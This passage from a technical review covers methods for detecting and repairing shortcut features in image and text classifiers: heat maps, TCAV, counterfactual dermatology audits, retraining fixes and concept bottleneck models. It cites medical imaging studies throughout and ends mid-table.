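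But the maps of sound networks also highlighted the tag. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps resembled a map of the tag alone slightly more for sound networks (0.76) than for flawed ones (0.71). An engineer who treated a bright tag as proof of a flaw would have rejected sound networks. The maps may not be entirely wrong, because the spurious score counts only changes in the predicted class, and a network can respond weakly to a tag without changing its prediction. Even so, the engineer can't tell from the map whether a response is weak or decides the diagnosis.

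Tan and colleagues produced similar false alarms with tables and simple pictures. They trained models on six features, only two of which affected the outcome, then changed one of the useless features in the test data so that it followed the outcome. The models could not have learned this link, so the explanations should have stayed the same. But for a small neural network, the match between the credits and the truly relevant features fell from 88–91% to 83–87%, depending on the method. In pictures of circles and squares, the explanations gave the shape less credit when every test square had a bright pixel in the corner. This test is looser than the one with hospital tags, because a network may react to a bright pixel that was never in its training data, and a map that marks the pixel would then be correct.

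The heat-map evidence on unknown shortcuts is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal them. Yet for three of the four methods, the maps of flawed and sound networks did differ on untagged images, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale. The engineer, however, has only one network and no sound version to compare it with. A difference on untagged images also wouldn't necessarily point to a tag, because two sound networks that started training from different random numbers might differ just as much.

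Guided backpropagation was the best method for a known tag and the worst for an unknown one. This fits earlier findings, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, that methods of this type hardly respond to changes in a network's upper layers. If a map depends little on what the network has learned, it will look much the same for a flawed network as for a sound one.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms. A radiologist marked the regions that doctors inspect to judge bone age, such as the finger joints and the wrist, and the team tested these as concepts along with the shortcuts. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but not on the blur. When the team tested only the medical concepts, they found no significant difference between flawed and sound networks. A specialist who tests every textbook concept but nothing else could therefore miss a shortcut such as a hospital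 tag.

The team also tried finding concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and testing each one. The software isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images they tested, and it didn't work for stripes or blur.

Influence rankings had a different weakness. For a tagged test image, a flawed network's most influential training images included more tagged ones, which is a useful clue for someone who thinks to test a tagged image. But a common measure of such rankings, the share of top examples that belong to the correct class, made the flawed networks look better than the sound ones. The share was higher in the flawed networks presumably because all the tagged training images belonged to one class.

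### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks that recognise dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told one randomly chosen group that the network might rely on shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw only predictions, and others also saw explanations of one kind. The median ratings were:

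| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV results clearly rejected the flawed network. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or TCAV results rated the flawed network one point lower than the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but the flawed network's median rating of 3 from the people who saw them is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop a hospital from using it.

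About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter had no familiarity with the field. The study doesn't describe them as experts on dogs. Its results are therefore limited evidence about specialists, who might recognise a suspicious pattern faster or trust a network too readily because its maps look medically sensible.

### Traces that people don't notice

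Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than these results suggest. They object that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between types of explanation. When they put in heat maps of pure noise, the measure for known shortcuts came to 0.965, compared with 1 for perfect maps. (Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the result presumably depends on details such as how the maps are scaled.)

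Their alternative replaces the engineer with a classifier. The shortcuts were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture. For each one, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks on images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which came from flawed networks, and tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, and guessing would score 0.5.

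Influence rankings scored 0.80 to 0.89, heat maps 0.72 to 0.83, and a method that extracts concepts 0.71 to 0.74. The most relevant results are for pictures that belonged to the affected class but didn't contain the shortcut, where influence rankings scored 0.88 to 0.94 and heat maps 0.84 to 0.90. The explanations for these pictures therefore contained traces of a shortcut that wasn't in the picture.

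This doesn't contradict the study with 200 people. The classifier had learned from the explanations of 140 networks, each labelled as having the flaw or not. An engineer with a single network has no such training data, and could only produce it by guessing the type of shortcut and planting it in many other networks. Cardozo and colleagues say the information is often imperceptible to people, and call for new techniques to extract it.

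### Proposing shortcuts and editing them out

If people recognise a shortcut mainly when they already suspect it, one remedy is to come up with more possible shortcuts and test for each one. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for models that classify text. In its main example, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The paper tests BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models whose shortcuts on this task other researchers had already documented.

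The procedure has five steps:

1. A large language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might act as shortcuts. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never", "no" or "not" in the second sentence. This produced 625 candidates.
2. After repairs and the removal of duplicates, a program runs the code on 5,000 examples. It keeps patterns that go with a particular label more often than chance would allow, both in one part of the data and in a separate part. The ten best go forward.
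3. The program looks at examples in which the pattern is present but the usual label is wrong. If the model still predicts that label unusually often, the pattern passes.
4. A language model rewrites examples as little as possible so that the pattern disappears but the correct answer stays the same. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
5. The program compares the probability that the classifier gives to the suspect label before and after the edit:

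$$\Delta p = p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited text}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{original text})$$

A shortcut counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For example, when the two sentences shared more than two words, removing the overlap lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 points on average. Removing negation words from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradicts" by 8 points. Three patterns that affected BERT had no clear effect on RoBERTa. Both models had learned from the same data, so analyzing the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

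The tenth pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, had the strongest link to its label but wasn't confirmed for either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong pattern in its data. That is true in general, but this example is weak evidence for it, because the test had only 27 usable pairs and the average fall of 7.4 points was about as large as for some of the confirmed patterns.

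### Why an edit is stronger evidence than a heat map

Changing a feature in an image directly tests whether the network relies on it. The edit also measures the size and direction of the effect, which distinguishes a weak response to a tag from a decisive one. A heat map shows which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them, and some features, like a blurred background, are hard to recognise on a map. Adebayo and colleagues needed to know for certain which of their networks relied on the tag, so they added it to images and counted the changed predictions.

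LIME, occlusion and Shapley values also change the input, so the distinction isn't absolute. But they usually blank out or recombine parts without regard to meaning, which can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. LIME and Shapley values then reduce the model's responses to one number per feature. A good edit instead produces a realistic case that differs from the original in one respect the expert can name.

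Producing such a case is difficult. In one example from UNMASK, the original second sentence claims that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version says that they "cannot" use it because the style is "unknown". The code counts this as free of negation because "cannot" isn't on its list of words. A model that responds to negation in general could respond to both versions, and the test would then underestimate its reliance on negation. The edit also removed three other patterns, so Ravuru and Srivastava describe the measured shift as an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

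A person checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 left the correct answer unchanged. When an edit does change the correct answer, the prediction should change too, so a changed prediction isn't evidence of a shortcut.

The confirmed patterns have some independent support. Retraining BERT to depend less on them raised its accuracy from 52% to 65% on a separate test set in which shared words are a misleading clue. Accuracy on the original task fell by at most about one percentage point.

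The method can show that BERT uses a feature, but a person has to decide whether it should. On a task of recognising toxic comments, the method's ten supposed shortcuts included words for religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Removing those words lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by roughly 43 to 52 percentage points. Most people would object to a filter that treats a mention of a religion as a sign of abuse. But the list also included insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are good reasons to call a comment toxic. Removing these had the largest effect, at about 67 points.

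The search also covers only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it would miss a model's reliance on a writer's style or a text's general topic. Still, word statistics would have found less. For toxic comments, a simple search for the words most typical of each label returned only insults, while UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had labelled in the dataset.

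### Explanations that language models write themselves

A large language model can also give reasons for its own answers, in sentences a doctor can read without learning about gradients. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) scores such explanations by how well they match what specialists consider relevant. Its seven tasks include predicting sepsis from hospital records, predicting cardiac arrest from heart traces, and recognising emotions in online comments.

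For each task, a language model drafted a list of criteria from the research literature, and specialists corrected it. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes rapid deterioration more likely. The specialists left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. This may mean that the drafts were good, or that people tend to accept a plausible list they are given.

Another language model scores each explanation. It splits the explanation into separate claims and discards any that the patient's record doesn't support or that don't help to explain the answer. It then rates each remaining claim 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how fully it matches a criterion. The score is the average over all claims, with discarded ones counting as 0. For example, suppose an explanation makes four claims. Two of them, a high temperature and a fast pulse, match fully. The third mentions blood pressure but is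 vague, so it gets half credit. The fourth, that the patient looks distressed, is discarded because it isn't in the record. The explanation scores $(1+1+0.5+0)/4 = 0.625$.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models that were available in January 2026. When the models were simply asked for an answer and an explanation, their average scores were 0.87 to 0.92 for recognising emotions but only 0.36 to 0.56 for sepsis. They found no consistent link between these scores and the accuracy of the answers.

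The scores measure agreement with experts, which is different from faithfulness. The scoring uses the patient's record, the answer, the explanation and the criteria, but nothing that shows how the model arrived at its answer. A model that predicts sepsis from the order in which a particular hospital lists its tests would score high if it wrote a textbook paragraph about fever and pulse, and low if it truthfully reported the shortcut. Havaldar and colleagues suggest training models to write explanations that match the criteria better, which could make the text more convincing to doctors without changing the features behind the answer. Testing whether a model that cites a fever relies on it would require setting the temperature in the record to normal and checking whether the predicted risk falls.

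## Case reports: wrong features found in opaque image models

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know what an explanation should reveal. The models described next, for pneumonia, hip fractures, COVID-19 and skin cancer, used wrong features that nobody had planted. To find these features, researchers needed either test data on which a shortcut stopped working or a method that could reveal features nobody had thought to test.

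### Failures on new or rebalanced data

Zech's pneumonia network looked accurate until the team tested it on X-rays from Indiana, where its AUC dropped. The drop alone didn't show the cause, and only further experiments suggested that the network was using features that identified the hospital. Such checks take a lot of data, and *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* used 158,323 X-rays from three institutions.

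A team with data from only one hospital system can look for shortcuts by rebalancing its test set. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that seemed moderately good at detecting hip fractures on X-rays. Networks could also tell from an X-ray which scanner had taken it. The scanner can be a clue to the diagnosis if, for instance, emergency and routine patients go to different machines. When the researchers chose test images so that the scanner and other facts about the patient and the hospital no longer predicted a fracture, the network did about as well as chance. This test doesn't require a radiologist to inspect the images, but it only covers facts that somebody recorded.

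Explanations contributed most in the case of COVID-19 detection. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Tests on images from other hospitals showed that the networks were unreliable, because they did much worse there than on held-out images from the sources of the training data. The researchers then used heat maps and computer-altered images to look for the cause. They found that the networks responded to text markers on the X-rays and to how patients were positioned, which suggested that these features were to blame.

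Many developers would have missed the problem. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that developers often test chest X-ray models only on images from the same population as the training data.

### Altering an image until the answer changes

Heat maps are a poor fit for checking which features a skin cancer network uses. A dermatologist judges a mole by its colours, pigment pattern and texture, which all occupy the same pixels, so a map that highlights the mole doesn't show which of them the network used.

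DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, therefore audited five skin-cancer classifiers with counterfactual images. A counterfactual is an altered version of an input that makes the classifier give a different answer. The five classifiers were:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier whose creators had called it "dermatologist-level"
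- ModelDerm, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- a classifier modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer

The team tested all five classifiers on telling melanomas from harmless growths that resemble them. They used 889 ordinary photographs and 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. None of the five performed satisfactorily on a third collection of 282 photographs, the only one known not to overlap with any classifier's training data.

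The audit worked as follows:

1. The team trained a generative network for each classifier and each of the two main collections, ten in all. The network learned to alter an image so that it stayed close to the original, looked realistic and got a chosen answer from the classifier.
2. For each image, the generative network made one version that the classifier called benign and another that it called malignant. The team compared these two with each other and not with the original. If the network blurred everything slightly, for instance, both versions would be blurred and nobody would mistake the blur for a clue.
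3. The team discarded pairs that failed to get opposite answers from the classifier, and pairs with visible defects such as marks like water droplets.
4. Two dermatologists independently looked at the remaining pairs, which the team had shuffled and blinded. They said which image looked more like a melanoma and then described the differences in their own words.
5. The team counted the descriptions over thousands of images. They linked a feature to "malignant" if the dermatologists saw more of it in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one, and applied the same rule to "benign".

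Suppose the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 60 pairs, and the benign version was pinker in 45 of them and less pink in the other 15. Since 45 is more than twice 15, pinkness would count as a sign that pushes this classifier towards "benign".

The method requires the generative network to change only features that affect the classifier. An earlier version could also change other features, so a dermatologist might have described an irrelevant difference. DeGrave and colleagues modified the training so that the network would change a feature only if doing so moved the classifier's output in the desired direction.

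### What the dermatologists accepted

The classifiers used a mixture of textbook signs and features that no guideline mentions:

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | Towards malignant, with one exception | Sound |
| Irregular pigment network in the mole | Towards malignant for three classifiers | Sound |
| More colours in the mole | Usually towards malignant | Sound |
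| Blue-white veil over the mole | Mainly affects the competition-style classifier | Sound, a specific sign of melanoma |
| Redness of the surrounding skin | Varies | Unclear, as it occurs with melanoma and with harmless growths |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varies | Unclear, may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair | Usually towards benign in dermatoscope images | Unclear, may reveal the part of the body |
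| Grooves in the surrounding skin | Towards benign for two classifiers | Unclear, may reveal body part, age or sun exposure |
| Pinker tint across the image | Varies | Almost certainly wrong |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant in ordinary photographs | Worrying |

A darker mole was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It had its usual effect except when ModelDerm classified dermatoscope images, a type of image its developers had never trained it on.

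The features marked "unclear" are hard to judge because they may carry real information. Sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma, so brown spots could legitimately help a classifier. But they pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant", and these can't both be right for the same patients. The dermatologists could name the feature and suggest why it might matter, but they would need patient data to determine whether its link to melanoma holds.

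Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the ordinary photographs. It was most prominent for the competition-style classifier, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generative network may have been simulating darker skin or dimmer light, and the audit can't separate the two. Relying on either could harm patients with dark skin, because camera makers often tune colours for light skin.

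The audit also helped explain individual mistakes. Scanoma classified one harmless growth as malignant because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team found the growth suspicious for the same reasons and would have taken a tissue sample. Another false alarm occurred partly because the skin around the growth lacked prominent grooves, which a dermatologist wouldn't consider a sign of malignancy.

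Scanoma matched the dermatologists' judgments of which image in a pair looked malignant more closely than any other classifier did, but some others detected melanoma more accurately. Someone who chose the classifier that best matched the dermatologists would therefore not have chosen the most accurate one.

### Testing the pink tint directly

The generative network can change several features at once, so the team wanted to confirm their findings by changing one feature alone, which they could do for colour. They shifted the tint of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed formula and recorded each classifier's output. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign, lowering its output by up to 0.17, and made Scanoma's more malignant. Both effects matched what the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested.

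A phone camera's automatic colour correction makes similar shifts, so two photographs of the same mole could get different answers. The team couldn't repeat this test for most other features, because no existing tool could reliably add a feature such as a pigment network without changing anything else. The evidence for those features depends on the generative network having learned to make only relevant changes.

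The counts also don't measure how strongly a feature affects a classifier. A feature may have a high count because it is common in the images or because dermatologists notice it easily. Dermatologists won't record a change that is too subtle for them to notice, even if it has a large effect on the classifier's output.

### Signs that experts can't see or didn't know

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks could infer patients' recorded race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do. The networks could still do it after the team degraded the images so much that a person could hardly make anything out. None of the several explanations the team tested, such as differences in body size, accounted for the result.

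The finding shows that information about race is available to networks trained to diagnose disease, just as information about the hospital was available to Zech's network. It doesn't prove that diagnostic networks use race, but experts would find this hard to rule out with the usual checks. A radiologist can't recognise the sign of race on a heat map or describe it in a pair of altered images, and nobody knows what to edit out of an X-ray to remove it. A hospital can still compare the model's errors between groups of patients, which could reveal unequal performance but wouldn't identify the feature behind it.

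In colon cancer, by contrast, a model led pathologists to a warning sign they hadn't known about. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict survival from images of tumour tissue. They then grouped small patches of the images by appearance and looked for groups associated with high predicted risk. One group showed tumour cells next to fat tissue, a pattern pathologists could learn to recognise from examples. In a later study, *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), pathologists scored the pattern themselves, and their scores predicted patients' survival.

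Unfamiliarity is a reason to investigate a feature, but not enough to call it wrong. A pathologist who rejected every unfamiliar feature would have rejected this pattern. People accepted it because they could see it, score it without the network and compare the scores with patient outcomes. So far, people have not been able to see the race signal.

### Repairing a model by changing its data

When experts decide that a feature is wrong, they can stop an additive model from using it by editing a curve, but a deep network spreads its use of a feature over many weights. The most direct repair is to remove the affected images from the training data, or edit the feature out of them, and train the model again. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that this requires the full training set, can be expensive and may discard useful information.

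*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tests two less demanding ways to rebalance the data. Both start by sorting images into groups by diagnosis and shortcut. For example, if most cancer images come from hospital B, the four groups are healthy tissue from hospital A, healthy tissue from B, cancer from A and cancer from B.

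Deep feature reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. It assumes that the network has already learned the right features but gives them too little weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) retrains every layer and gives extra weight to the groups with the largest errors.

Images also need labels showing whether they contain the shortcut, and Pahde and colleagues describe a way to speed up the labelling. They start with a few images that contain, say, a ruler, and find the direction in one of the network's inner layers that corresponds to rulers, as TCAV does. They then rank all other images by how far they lie along that direction, and a person checks the highest-ranked ones. This method found rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays that were missing from the existing labels.

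### Penalising the use of marked regions

If the shortcut has a fixed outline, an expert can mark it on the image and let the training discourage the network from using that region. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, start from an older method called "right for the right reasons", which adds a penalty to the usual training loss $\ell$:

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\,\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2$$

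The mask $m$ is 1 for pixels the expert marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, so the penalty counts only the gradient in the marked region. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model computes $2x_1+3x_2$, where $x_2$ is the brightness of a hospital tag the expert marked as irrelevant. The penalty is $3^2\lambda = 9\lambda$, and it falls to $2.25\lambda$ if training halves the tag's weight. The weight on $x_1$ adds no penalty.

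But a gradient can be zero for a feature that matters, for instance if the network reacts to the tag only when it is a little darker than in the training images. Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient anywhere within a small range of changes $\xi$ to the marked region:

$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\rVert$$

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the team approximates it by trying random changes, searching step by step for a bad one, or calculating an upper limit that holds for every change within the range.

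One test on skin-lesion images measured accuracy separately for several groups of images. An ordinary network averaged 82% across the groups but only 52% in the worst one. The older penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 63% but lowered the average to 73%. With random changes, the new penalty reached 78% in the worst group and 87% on average, while the upper-limit version reached 72% and 85%. The worst-group results varied by several points between training runs, so the ranking of the new versions is uncertain.

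Drawing masks for every image would take experts a long time, but in tests with artificial shortcuts, Ghitu and colleagues found that masks for a fifth of the training images were enough. But masks can't help with a pink tint, because it covers the mole too.

### Suppressing a direction inside the network

A tint may still correspond to a direction in one of the network's inner layers. Let $a$ be the layer's activity for an image, $v$ the shortcut's direction (with length 1) and $z$ the average activity for images without the shortcut. A method called P-ClArC replaces $a$ with

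$$a' = a - v\,v^\top(a-z)$$

This sets the activity along $v$ to the same value for every image and leaves the rest unchanged. If $v=(1,0)$, $z=(1,4)$ and $a=(5,2)$, then $a'=(1,2)$. The later layers can no longer use this direction to detect the shortcut.

The method can also damage a feature the network should use. Suppose signs of disease move the activity by $(0.6,0.8)$. After the correction they move it by only $(0,0.8)$, so the network loses part of the medical signal, which Pahde and colleagues call collateral damage. One remedy is a reactive version that corrects only images that appear to contain the shortcut. Another method, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty for responding to changes along $v$ instead of correcting the activity.

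Pahde and colleagues tested the reactive version on networks with planted shortcuts, comparing accuracy on clean images with accuracy on images given the shortcut regardless of diagnosis. For images of the digestive tract with a false timestamp, the repaired network scored 0.97 on clean images and 0.92 with the timestamp added. For chest X-rays with raised brightness, it scored 0.81 and 0.76. For skin images with a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.60 when the circle was added, so the repaired network still relied on it heavily.

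### How well the repairs work

Delzer and Bender compare these repairs with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which uses counterfactual images. A generative method alters each training image until the flawed network's prediction changes, and an expert says whether the correct label has changed too. If the network now predicts cancer but the expert still sees healthy tissue in a different colour, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with the label "healthy". The added images contradict the shortcut, and the expert doesn't have to name it.

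One test used 1,000 microscope images of healthy tissue and breast cancer metastases from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour. In the first version, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer images came from the other. The unrepaired network correctly classified 99% of the validation images, which had the same imbalance, but only 55% of a balanced test set. In the second version, the healthy images came equally from both hospitals, but 98% of the cancer images came from one.

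Another test used 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which eggs mature. The right feature for telling resting follicles from growing ones is the number of cell layers around the egg. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, so size is a naturally occurring shortcut in the data, but it isn't a valid criterion.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, in per cent, with the accuracy in the worst group in brackets:

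| Repair | Tissue, first version | Tissue, second version | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 (9.2) | 75.4 (42.1) | 72.5 (48.1) |
| Deep feature reweighting | 63.2 (23.0) | 81.8 (60.5) | 82.7 (70.8) |
| Group DRO | 72.6 (53.9) | 81.0 (75.6) | 79.2 (66.7) |
| P-ClArC | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 76.6 (66.7) |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3 (68.7) | 75.1 (54.9) | 79.8 (66.7) |
| CFKD | 78.7 (45.9) | 75.4 (36.2) | 83.9 (66.7) |

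CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine tests, which also included photographs of faces and artificial images. Bender helped to develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. CFKD failed on the second version of the tissue data, where the model performed worse on the worst group than before the repair.

CFKD's results also assume a very reliable expert. A second network, trained on balanced data, stood in for the human and judged four altered versions of every image. For the tissue data, that makes 4,000 images, which would take a pathologist a long time to review.

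Delzer and Bender helped the other four repairs in a different way, by giving them the correct shortcut label for every image. In practice, someone would have to produce these labels. When the team tried to get them by clustering the network's heat maps, the repairs usually worked less well. On the follicles, RR-ClArC's average fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the unrepaired network. In the first version of the tissue data, the clustering picked out a black bar in some images instead of the difference in colour, so the team couldn't use its labels.

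The black bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it was a possible second shortcut. A network could still use the bar after a repair that addressed only the colour.

It was also hard to choose the best settings for a repair, because the validation data for the tissue images had only two images in each of the rarest groups. A single image could change a group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. Delzer and Bender could measure the effect of each repair because they had 6,800 balanced test images. A hospital whose cancer images nearly all come from one scanner would first have to collect cancer images from other scanners, and healthy images from that scanner, to find out whether its repair had worked.

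## Networks that predict through named concepts, and tests of them

The repairs for image models start with a network that already relies on the wrong feature. Concept bottlenecks, which are networks that predict through named concepts, are meant to prevent this. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

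Their knee model grades arthritis from 0 to 3. One part of the network, $g$, turns the X-ray into estimates of ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other part, $f$, computes the grade from those ten estimates alone. Radiologists have to supply the concept values for every training image, but not for new ones.

For an image $x$ with grade $y$ and concept values $c_j$, the loss is

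$$\bigl(f(g(x))-y\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j\bigl(g_j(x)-c_j\bigr)^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong grade and the second penalises wrong concepts, with $\lambda$ setting how much the concepts count.

In a toy version with two concepts, the predicted grade is $0.2 + 0.5 \times \text{spur} + 0.4 \times \text{narrowing}$. For an image of a healthy knee, the network estimates 2.4 for spur and 0.5 for narrowing, so it predicts a grade of $0.2+1.2+0.2=1.6$. If a radiologist sees that the "spur" is a blemish on the image and sets its value to 0, the grade falls to 0.4. If the correct grade and concept values are all 0, the original prediction has a squared-error loss of $2.56+6.01\lambda$, where $\lambda$ weights the concept errors. With $\lambda=1$, most of the loss comes from the concepts. With $\lambda=0.01$, they contribute only 0.06, so training does little to ensure that the "spur" value measures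 spurs.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent: $f$ learns from the radiologists' concept values and $g$ learns separately to estimate them. The two parts only meet when the model makes predictions.
- Sequential: $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from $g$'s estimates, including their errors.
- Joint: both parts learn together by minimising the loss above.

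The researchers simulated an expert's corrections by replacing the model's concept estimates with the recorded values. Correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model benefited most when all ten were corrected, but without corrections it did slightly worse than the others. A joint model with $\lambda=0.01$ got slightly worse when given the correct values, which suggests that its concept scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after.

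In the real knee model, $f$ is a small neural network, so a radiologist can change the concepts but can't see directly how each one affects the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced $f$ with a weighted sum, as in the toy version, the model was about as accurate without corrections, but correcting the concepts helped less, and they couldn't explain why.

### Accuracy compared with an unrestricted network

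| Model | Knees: typical error in the grade | Birds: species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unrestricted network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee-grading task, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the unrestricted network. But this task suits the method unusually well, because radiologists use the same concepts to decide the grade. On the bird task, where the bottleneck models had to tell 200 species apart using 112 attributes, all of them were less accurate than the unrestricted network.

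Koh and colleagues also tested whether the bottleneck protects against a shortcut. They pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training and switched the backgrounds for testing. The unrestricted network got 62.7% of the test birds wrong, and the joint bottleneck got 48.2% wrong. A concept such as a black wing occurs in many species, and therefore on many backgrounds, so the background predicts it poorly. The protection is only partial and would be weaker for a concept that nearly always appears with the same shortcut. If most X-rays with bone spurs came from one hospital, $g$ could estimate "bone spur" from the hospital's tag.

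Most later work has relied on the bird photographs. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that 72 of the 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020 used them, while only six used the knee X-rays. To control the conditions, they created pictures of two types of robot that differ in features such as the shape of the head or feet. An unrestricted network identified 88% of the robots correctly.

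A bottleneck with exactly the right concepts scored 84.5% without corrections and 92.0% with perfect corrections. In practice, experts would have to work out the concepts from the examples they have. The team simulated this with training pictures that contained only six of the ten foot shapes. The resulting bottleneck scored 77.6%. Correcting every concept on its list raised that only to 85.7%, because the list had no entries for the missing shapes.

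Corrections helped less when the expert made mistakes. With the right concepts and an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, accuracy was 88.6% when the expert corrected at most one concept per robot, but 86.0% when they corrected all of them. A doctor who reviews every estimate may therefore add more errors than one who reviews only the estimates that matter most.

The robot example also shows that a reasonable edit can make expert corrections less useful. Whether a robot has knees matters slightly for its type, but the network couldn't detect knees better than chance. Someone might reasonably stop the model from using this concept in the wrong direction, which here meant setting its weight to zero. This raised accuracy before corrections, but knees were the concept the expert most often needed to correct, so correcting every concept now added only 1 to 2 points instead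 of about 8.

A bottleneck has a clearer advantage when the answer follows a strict rule. Skirzyński and colleagues had models check whether pictures of Sudoku boards were valid, and pass uncertain boards to a person so that 99% of the remaining answers would be right. The concepts were the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The bottleneck handled 80% of the boards, while the unrestricted network handled 3%. The unrestricted network probably did worse because it had to learn the whole rule at once from only 1,000 boards.

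The benefits for real people depend on the task. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 705 members of the public. In the first, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time alone, 81% when they saw the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, such as "time pressure". The last two figures don't differ significantly. But when the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts without being able to change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. Across both studies, concepts helped when people found the task hard, could easily recognise the concepts, and tried changing them.

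### Leakage: when a concept score carries something else

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a network with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which can't separate cats from dogs because both animals have both. Suppose the network gives cats 0.98 for fur and 0.96 for tail, and gives dogs 0.96 for fur and 0.98 for tail. All four scores correctly mean "yes", but $f$ can still tell the animals apart by which score is higher. This is called leakage, and a person can't notice it by reading the list of concepts. In an X-ray model, the score for "bone spur" could carry information about the hospital in the same way.

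Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training knee models with a single concept. No single concept should be enough to grade a knee well. They compared these models with one that received the radiologists' recorded value for the same concept:

| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
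|---|---|---|
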